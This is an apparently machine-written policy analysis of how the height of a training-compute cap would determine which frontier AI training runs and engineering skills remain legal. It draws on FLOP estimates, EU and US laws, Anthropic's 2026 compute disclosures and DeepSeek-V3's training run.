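# How the height of a training-compute cap affects how much frontier AI engineering stays legal

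## What a training-compute cap limits and how to measure the practice it leaves

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. A training run that exceeds the cap is illegal, whatever the developer intends to do with the model. Several proposed international agreements on AI include such a cap, in most cases to stop anyone from building systems that people cannot control. The proposed caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

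The height of a training-compute cap determines which training runs engineers may still carry out. Training one of the largest models of the day (a frontier run) means planning the run, launching it on thousands of chips, repairing it when it breaks and seeing it through to a usable model. This skilled work is called frontier practice here, and the part of it that stays legal under a cap is the permitted share. The permitted share is nearly all of frontier practice if the cap is high, but only some of it if the cap is low. Its size presumably affects how fast a company or country could return to large-scale training, whether lawfully after a pause or secretly during one. No study has measured how well the skills survive under a cap. We can work out which activities stay legal, but the answer depends on how the drafters count computation and how we define the share.

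### Counting the operations in a training run

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and it relates to training compute as speed relates to distance. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. This assumes the chip runs at its rated speed all week. No chip does so in practice, so real totals are lower.

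A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. It includes training on examples of good answers, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and the algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

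For pretraining there is a simple estimate of the compute C:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, another 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as comparing tokens with one another in long texts, but it is good enough to estimate a run's compute to the nearest factor of ten.

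GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a third of what the strictest proposed cap would allow, so the run would have been legal under any of the proposed caps.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and the model uses 40 billion of those parameters for each token. Counting only active parameters gives 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 2.4 × 10^25, which is above a 10^25 cap. The active count is the right one because it tracks the operations the chips perform.

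Post-training is harder to count because in reinforcement learning the model first has to generate text to learn from, and the developer may throw most of it away. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They pointed out that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers have since moved much more compute into reinforcement learning, so a cap that ignored it would now leave a sizeable amount of training compute uncapped.

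The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute counts under the EU's AI Act. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A provider that generates private synthetic data must count the compute used to generate it, including for discarded samples, so a provider that makes 100 samples and keeps 10 counts all 100. A provider that builds on existing weights must add the compute that went into those weights. This last rule would matter a great deal under a cap, because without it a developer could train up to the limit, save the model and start a fresh count from there.

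Under the EU's method, providers may leave evaluations, the training of separate reward models, and the training of a parent model whose outputs teach a smaller one out of a model's compute total. They may also leave out exploratory research, where the compute improves the model only "through lessons learnt by humans". This last exclusion matters most for the survival of skills. If a cap used the same method, a laboratory's engineers could keep learning from as many experiments as it could pay for, provided each stayed below the cap, because none would count towards the final model's total. Restricting those experiments would take a separate limit on total research compute.

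The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. This tolerance is harmless for a reporting duty, but it is more of a problem under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, because a run that its developer reports at 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^25 and so have been illegal.

### From a cap to a number of chips

Dividing a compute cap by the speed a chip sustains gives the amount of chip time the cap allows. The usual unit is the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. In a well-run training job, an H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A thousand H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, and ten thousand could perform 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

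| Training compute (FLOP) | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

These times depend on utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Nvidia rates the H100 at just under 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so the figure of 4 × 10^14 assumes about 40% utilization. The rest is lost while chips wait for data, for other chips or for someone to replace a broken part. At 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the 29-day run would take 39 days, and at 5 × 10^14 it would take 23. Under a cap on total FLOP, better engineering could shorten a run but would not allow a larger one, because only the operations performed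 would count toward the cap.

The number format has a similar effect. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak speed, so at the same utilization the 29-day run takes about 15 days. Real runs gain somewhat less because engineers keep the more delicate steps in a finer format. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally regardless of precision, so switching to 8 bits shortens the run without changing how much compute is counted. A cap could instead weight operations by their bit length. United States export controls do this with a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. Under such a cap, an 8-bit operation would count half as much as a 16-bit one, and a team that mastered 8-bit training could legally perform twice as many operations.

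Chips also need buildings and electricity, which an inspector would look for. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts. They conclude that satellites can reliably identify a data centre above that size by its cooling equipment, as long as nobody is trying to hide it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. Combined with the table, their figures mean that a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP needs a facility at the edge of easy detection, while a month-long run of 10^24 FLOP needs one well below it. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open-source analysis, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

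The same arithmetic applies to lawful work. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a team that can train for a month needs only about a thousand H100s. But a cap on total FLOP does not forbid running 100,000 chips for seven hours, and a team might do so just to stay in practice.

### Reporting thresholds in current law

Nearly all the training-compute figures that governments have written into law are reporting thresholds rather than caps. A developer that exceeds one takes on duties, such as disclosure or risk assessment, but may still train as large a model as it likes.

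The EU's AI Act sets the lowest of the well-known compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These sanctions concern how the provider manages and markets the model, and exceeding the threshold is not itself an offence.

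The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments were urging an update and tens of models would soon pass the threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July to simplify its implementation, so the 10^25 figure is best cited as of April 2026.

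California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way of producing evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

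Federal drafts have mostly copied California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A 2025 bill used it to identify the systems that the Department of Energy would have to test, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, uses the same threshold and adds a revenue test for developers, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, also uses the threshold and increases a company's duties as its revenue and spending rise. The House referred that bill to committee on 23 July.

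| Law or draft | Status | Threshold | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | 10^25 FLOP (April 2026 text) | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | 10^26 operations | Duties for developers above a revenue level |
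| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 version, in committee | 10^26 operations | Duties that grow with revenue and spending |

By December 2026, American bills had begun to go beyond reporting requirements. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and found that all three would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before release. SAFE goes further and would let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, enforce bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious such input, so the clause could be used to impose a cap without new legislation, though nobody has yet named a height. In California, State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the compute that large developers use to build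 more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Unlike a limit on each run, a limit on a developer's compute would also restrict small experiments.

Heim and Koessler defended training compute as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it, and anyone who reduces it to escape the rules will generally get a weaker model. These advantages apply to a cap as much as to a reporting threshold. But they also called compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and argued that it should not normally determine by itself which safety measures a developer must take. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute alone if regulators could lift them later. Setting a cap too low is a more serious mistake than setting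 a reporting threshold too low, because it forbids harmless runs and the engineering practice they involve instead of just adding paperwork. Supporters of caps can reply that evaluating a model's capabilities requires training it first, which is the step they want to prevent.

### The proposed caps

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four of these, all from 2025, specify amounts of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the lowest cap, on the ground that a cap should stay below the level where danger begins. *Building the Pause Button*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, has the next lowest. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony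 Aguirre, share the highest.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Speed banned above | Monitoring or licensing starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | none | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

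Three of the four proposals have a middle zone, where work is legal under supervision. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, supervision means monitoring, and engineers get as much practice on a monitored run as on an unmonitored one. Miotti and Aguirre would require licences between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. If the regulator refused most licences, the effective cap would be closer to 10^25, and 10^27 would be a poor guide to what engineers were doing.

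Limits on computing speed can matter more than caps on total training compute. An H100's peak is about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s corresponds to about 10,000 of them and 10^20 to about 100,000. Suppose the limits refer to peak speed and apply to the cluster on which a team trains. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^19. At 40% utilization, the largest cluster it allows would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and in three months would reach only about 3 × 10^25. Under Aguirre's limit of 10^20, reaching 10^27 would take 289 days, which is long for a training run but conceivable. On this reading, the two proposals leave very different amounts of practice legal despite their identical caps, and the effect of *A Narrow Path* is much closer to that of the 10^25 proposals than its 10^27 cap would imply.

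### Three measures of the permitted share

The simplest measure is the run-size ratio, which is the cap divided by the compute of the largest run to date. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, a cap of 10^25 FLOP has a ratio of 1%. The ratio needs only two numbers, although outsiders often have to estimate the second, and it shows how far the largest legal run falls short of the frontier. It also makes every low cap look severe, because training compute has grown so fast, by about four times a year since 2010 according to Heim and Koessler. At that pace, a run at 1% of the frontier matches the frontier of a little over three years earlier, when the engineers working on it were already experienced.

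The compute share measures where a laboratory's effort goes. It is the fraction of the compute a laboratory uses for training and experiments in a year, excluding compute for serving customers, that goes into runs below the cap. The year must be one before the cap took effect, because afterwards every law-abiding laboratory would have moved its chips to legal work and would score 100%.

The skill share is the fraction of the distinct skills of frontier practice that people still exercise. A workable list has seven:

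- Data preparation, which means collecting text, removing duplicates and rubbish, and choosing the mixture.
- Architecture choice, such as the number of layers and whether to use a mixture of experts.
- Forecasting from small runs, in which engineers fit a scaling law (a curve relating a model's error to its size, data or compute) and use it to predict how a much larger model will turn out.
- Parallel training, or dividing the model and its data among thousands of chips without leaving most of them idle.
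- Fault recovery: finding the failed chip or cable and restarting from a saved copy with little lost work.
- Stability control, which is noticing that training has begun to go wrong and correcting it before the run is ruined.
- Post-training.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how far the measures can diverge. It spends 10^27 FLOP in one year, half of it on a flagship run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Four medium runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each account for another 20%, a hundred runs of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each for another 20%, and thousands of experiments below 10^24 FLOP for the remaining 10%.

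| Cap (FLOP) | Run-size ratio | Compute share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 10^25 | 2% | 30% |
| 10^26 | 20% | 50% |
| 10^27 | 200% | 100% |

At a cap of 10^25, the run-size ratio is 2% but the compute share is 30%, because most of this laboratory's runs are small. A laboratory that put nearly all its compute into one giant run would have the same ratio but a compute share close to zero.

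The skill share at 10^25 FLOP depends on what counts as exercising a skill. If practice at any scale counts, all seven skills survive, since a run of that size still needs clean data, a sound architecture, parallel chips and someone to restart it when it fails. A stricter standard would count a skill only if the smaller run poses the same problems as the flagship. That might exclude parallel training, fault recovery and stability control, if their hard cases appear only on the largest clusters. It might also exclude forecasting, because nobody could check the predictions against a full-size run. Three of the seven skills, or 43%, would then remain. Which standard is right is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs by skill.

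The treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its general cap. A team that specialises in reinforcement learning would be affected first, but the run-size ratio doesn't reflect this limit because it uses only the general cap. The ratio can also understate the practice that remains, because it ignores cluster size. Under a 10^25 cap with no speed limit, a team could train on 100,000 H100s for just under three days. It would get real practice in parallel training and some in fault recovery, but none in keeping a run healthy for three months. Its run-size ratio would be 2%, the same as for a team that spent 29 days on a tenth of the chips.

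## A cap at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP: Anthropic's models of 2026

Developers rarely publish how much compute their largest training runs use, which makes it hard to work out what a high cap would forbid. This matters most for caps of 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, because the largest runs of 2026 are near that size and an estimate that is off by a factor of three can put a run on the wrong side of the cap. Of the two figures, only 10^27 appears as a cap in the treaty proposals. But 10^26 is already the reporting threshold in California and in most federal drafts, and legislators who wanted a cap could reuse it.

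### What Anthropic disclosed

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's chief architect, wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute its models need. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

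*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the same day by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low compute figures to rapid improvements in algorithms. He also forecast, in 凤凰网's paraphrase, that a developer that put no limit on its own research might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan was talking about the frontier of capability, which a model can reach without coming from one of the year's largest runs, the ones a cap removes.

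It was unclear at first whether the figure covered only pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a clarification on McCandlish's X account that the figure includes post-training. A pretraining-only figure would have been much less informative, because reinforcement learning now takes a sizeable part of a model's compute and could have pushed many of the totals above 10^26.

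Anthropic did not give a compute total for any model, name the models above 10^26 FLOP or explain its counting method. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its private synthetic data took another 3 × 10^25 to generate. The European Commission's method includes both, so the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the run would break a 10^26 cap. A company that counted only training would report 8 × 10^25, which is under the cap.

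The statement also covers only released models. 凤凰网 lists three models that Anthropic had kept internal, dating from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on AECI, Anthropic's index of results on many capability tests, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly released Claude model. Its training compute is unknown.

### Estimates of the largest runs

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of models partly from what they cost to serve, replied to backslashN that "most" leaves plenty of room for exceptions. He guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable line, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below 10^26.

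Nesov revised his estimate after the disclosure. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. Under the 6ND formula, that gave his published estimate of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, a quarter of the old figure. If this is right, post-training could have used at most another 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP before the total passed 10^26. Since an informed outsider was apparently wrong by a factor of four about a well-known model family, other outside estimates deserve at least that much doubt.

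Nesov uses a working figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. He expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company would delay that run by at least six weeks, and Nesov gives January 2027 as the new date.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, gave a higher figure for existing models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. This is a round number not tied to a particular model, and Sacks was arguing that 10^25 is far too low a threshold. His figure is compatible with McCandlish's statement, because Sacks was describing the largest models in the industry and McCandlish was describing most of one company's models.

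| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Cap of 10^26 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26 | McCandlish's statement | Legal | Legal |
| Opus 4 models, pretraining only | 7 × 10^25 | Implied by Nesov's guesses | Legal | Legal |
| Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's working figure | Illegal | Legal |
| Leading frontier models | About 10^27 | Sacks, in EconoTimes | Illegal | Borderline |
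| Anthropic's next large run | 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's guess | Illegal | Illegal |

Only the first row is based on a developer's own account. If the other rows are roughly right, a 10^27 FLOP cap would have stopped little or nothing in 2026. It might have stopped an Anthropic run for the first time in January 2027.

### The dispute over 10^25

Sacks gave his figure during an argument about reporting thresholds. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for safety duties on large developers to begin at 10^25 FLOP, according to 凤凰网. In October Sacks attacked a bill Anthropic had drafted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of a post in which he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November he also compared that threshold with 10^27, which is a hundred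 times higher, and complained that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms can.

Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that he said Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. He noted that many of the rules the company has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or level of spending on training.

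McCandlish's figures weaken Sacks's comparison. Most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below them, not a factor of a hundred, and a threshold of 10^26 would not cover them. These figures are convenient for Anthropic's lobbying, which is a reason to want the totals for each model. Sacks's "eventually" is better supported, since 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper every year and more small firms will reach it.

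His complaint about small firms only partly applies to a cap. A ban above 10^25 FLOP would restrict the largest laboratories the most. A startup training at 10^24 would be unaffected at first, although it could never grow into a competitor by training above the cap.

### What a 10^26 cap would have taken away

If a cap of 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, had applied throughout 2026, then by Nesov's guesses it would have prohibited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable runs and probably Opus 5.5. The Opus 4 models and presumably the smaller Sonnet and Haiku ones would have stayed legal. The run-size ratio would be about 33% if the year's largest run used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and 10% if it used 10^27. The compute share cannot be calculated, because Anthropic has not said how it divides its compute among runs.

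Most of the engineering skills would have stayed in use under a 10^26 FLOP cap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, and describes the engineering as writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing the training. All of this could continue on large clusters, because the cap allows a run of 29 days on 100,000 H100s, or 116 days on 25,000. A team could practise on a very large cluster or for several months, but not both at once. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 87 days on 100,000 H100s, would be illegal. Keeping a cluster of that size working for that long may be a distinct skill, mainly because hardware faults multiply with cluster size and running time.

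The cap would also limit the size of the model. With Nesov's ratio of 60 tokens for each active parameter, D = 60N, and the compute formula becomes

C ≈ 6N × 60N = 360N²

Solving for N gives about 530 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens at 10^26 FLOP, and about 1.7 trillion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens at 10^27. Ten times the compute makes the model and the data set each about three times larger (the square root of ten). The ratio of tokens to parameters is a guess about one kind of mixture-of-experts model, but any fixed ratio gives the same factor of three. Engineers who had worked only below a 10^26 cap would never have found 100 trillion tokens worth training on or kept training stable in a 1.7-trillion-parameter model. But they would have done both at about a third of the scale, and most people would consider that relevant experience.

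A cap would limit how far a team could check its forecasts from small runs. Kaplan points out that loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A team under a 10^26 FLOP cap could fit its loss curves at 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and check them at 10^26, but not beyond. If the cap were lifted and the team went straight to 10^27, it would be relying on a prediction for a run with ten times the compute of any it had tested.

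Some techniques also help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Under a 10^26 cap, a technique that helped only above that level would go undiscovered or would look useless in every legal test. Nobody knows how many such techniques exist between 10^26 and 10^27. There may not be many, because that range is only a factor of ten, compared with a factor of 100,000 in Davidson's example.

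All seven skills of frontier practice would remain, but engineers would lose the hardest versions of four (parallel training, fault recovery, stability control and forecasting), along with the experience of collecting data for the largest models and post-training them. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody has compared engineers who have worked above 10^26 FLOP with those who have not.

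Some models that Anthropic could have kept under a cap may depend on models it could not have trained. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly on the outputs of a larger Mythos model, a method called distillation. The EU's counting method leaves the larger model's training compute out of the smaller model's total, so Opus 4.8 could be counted as well below 10^26 FLOP and still depend on a run above it. Under a cap, engineers could still have trained a model of that size, but without the Mythos model's outputs it might have been worse. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining existing models between releases instead of starting over. A cap would have to count that compute cumulatively, and a model family that began below 10^26 could pass it after a few updates.

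### Whether the Anthropic case holds elsewhere

The word "most" is the weakest point in the evidence. Anthropic credited human research for making Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, so much stronger than its predecessors. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model, adds greater training compute as another likely factor and cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that pretraining in particular had grown or improved. If Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5 all used more than 10^26 FLOP, the frontier models below that level must be earlier ones that had lost their lead by December. The disclosure would then show that a laboratory under a 10^26 cap could have been at the frontier for part of 2026, which is a weaker claim than Kaplan's forecast.

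Anthropic's own scores suggest that the lag might be short. According to 凤凰网, Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 on AECI in September, higher than Fable 5 (169.9 in June) and Fable 5.1 (174.6 in August), although the Fable models belong to a larger class. Nesov estimates that new pretraining methods from 2026 are equivalent to about three times as much compute. He thinks a developer using them could match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26, but would need more than that to match Fable 5.2.

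OpenAI's history offers some further support. Its flagship models from o1 to the GPT-5 series shared one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the gains came from post-training alone, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 used less compute, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but a lower capability score (137 against 149). A ban on OpenAI's largest pretraining run of that period would have deprived its engineers of experience but had rather little effect on its customers.

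That period may have been unusual, however. SemiAnalysis attributes it partly to pretraining problems that OpenAI has since fixed, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. A company with less efficient methods than Anthropic would also need more compute for an equally good model, so it would reach a 10^26 cap sooner and lose more of its normal work. Willison (2025) reported in March of that year that even Anthropic expected its future models to be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company said was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

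The replies to the disclosure were mostly about enforcement. backslashN called it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. 2001zhaozhao concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which may still be more than 10^26 FLOP.

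A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, so a run of that size might go undetected. The efficiency that lets a laboratory keep most of its engineering practice under a 10^26 cap also makes the cap less useful for stopping frontier capabilities.

### The 10^27 proposals and their speed limits

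*Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, both propose a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which alone would have left nearly all the practice of 2026 legal. Their licensing rules would have affected far more of it, because they start at 10^25 FLOP. Every run with a compute figure in the table above exceeds that threshold, so Anthropic would have needed a regulator's permission to train its Opus and Fable models.

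The speed limits, read as before, allow clusters of about 100,000 H100s under Aguirre's proposal and 10,000 under that of Miotti and colleagues. At 40% utilization, the runs that Nesov describes would have taken these times on the largest legal cluster:

| Run | Aguirre, 10^20 FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues, 10^19 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 pretraining, 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 21 days | 7 months |
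| Fable 5.0, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 87 days | 2.4 years |

Aguirre's limit would have allowed all the Claude models in the table. *A Narrow Path* would in principle allow a run the size of Fable 5.0, but the run would be pointless because the model would be long out of date before it was finished. Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models were trained on a cluster equivalent to about 25,000 H100s. *A Narrow Path* would ban a cluster that size, however briefly it was used, and nobody could legally practise dividing a model among more than about 10,000 chips.

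Smaller clusters would need licences too, above about 1,000 H100s under Aguirre's proposal and about 100 under that of Miotti and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten identify two other practical differences between the proposals. Aguirre would restrict the bandwidth or latency of connections between chips, which could make parallel training harder even on a cluster of legal size. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, with no minimum amount of compute. A team doing reinforcement learning on a small model could therefore need a licence for its ordinary work even if it used far less than 10^27 FLOP.

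## A cap at 10^25 FLOP: DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a permitted run

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would forbid every run that the last section gave a compute figure for, from the Opus 4 models upwards. It would still allow DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 and that came close to the best American models of the day. DeepSeek also published an unusually full account of how it trained the model, which makes V3 a good case for working out what a team could do under this cap.

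### Why 10^25

The cap comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Most of the paper's argument is for having a compute limit at all, on much the same grounds that Heim and Koessler gave for using compute as a first filter. It adds that tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

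The first of the two papers Koopmanschap co-wrote does not derive the 10^25 FLOP figure. It mentions the figure as an example from other regulatory proposals and says that exceeding it would "trigger higher scrutiny", which sounds more like the EU's reporting threshold than a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless list it as a strict limit in the second paper, so the first was presumably also proposing a ban. The figure looks like a round number borrowed from existing policy rather than an estimate of where danger begins.

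Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the cap regularly, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The panel could adjust the cap whenever a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model had needed.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how hard this rule could be on engineers. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from the company, the model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's tests with about a tenth of the computation per token. If a panel had cut the cap by the same factor, to 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-V3 itself would have been illegal. A real panel might lower the cap more slowly, but under any version of the rule, engineers who get better results from small runs reduce the size of the runs they may do next.

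### The size of the run

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data, so the usual formula yields

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula's total is a third of the cap. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the formula. Their figure assumes texts of 4,096 tokens and presumably includes the token comparisons that the formula leaves out. It raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the cap.

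DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules.

| Stage | H800-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 95.6% |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | 4.3% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 100% |

Pretraining took about 54 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and test runs. Dividing the compute by the chip-hours gives a sustained speed of about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, slightly below the 4 × 10^14 assumed in the first section.

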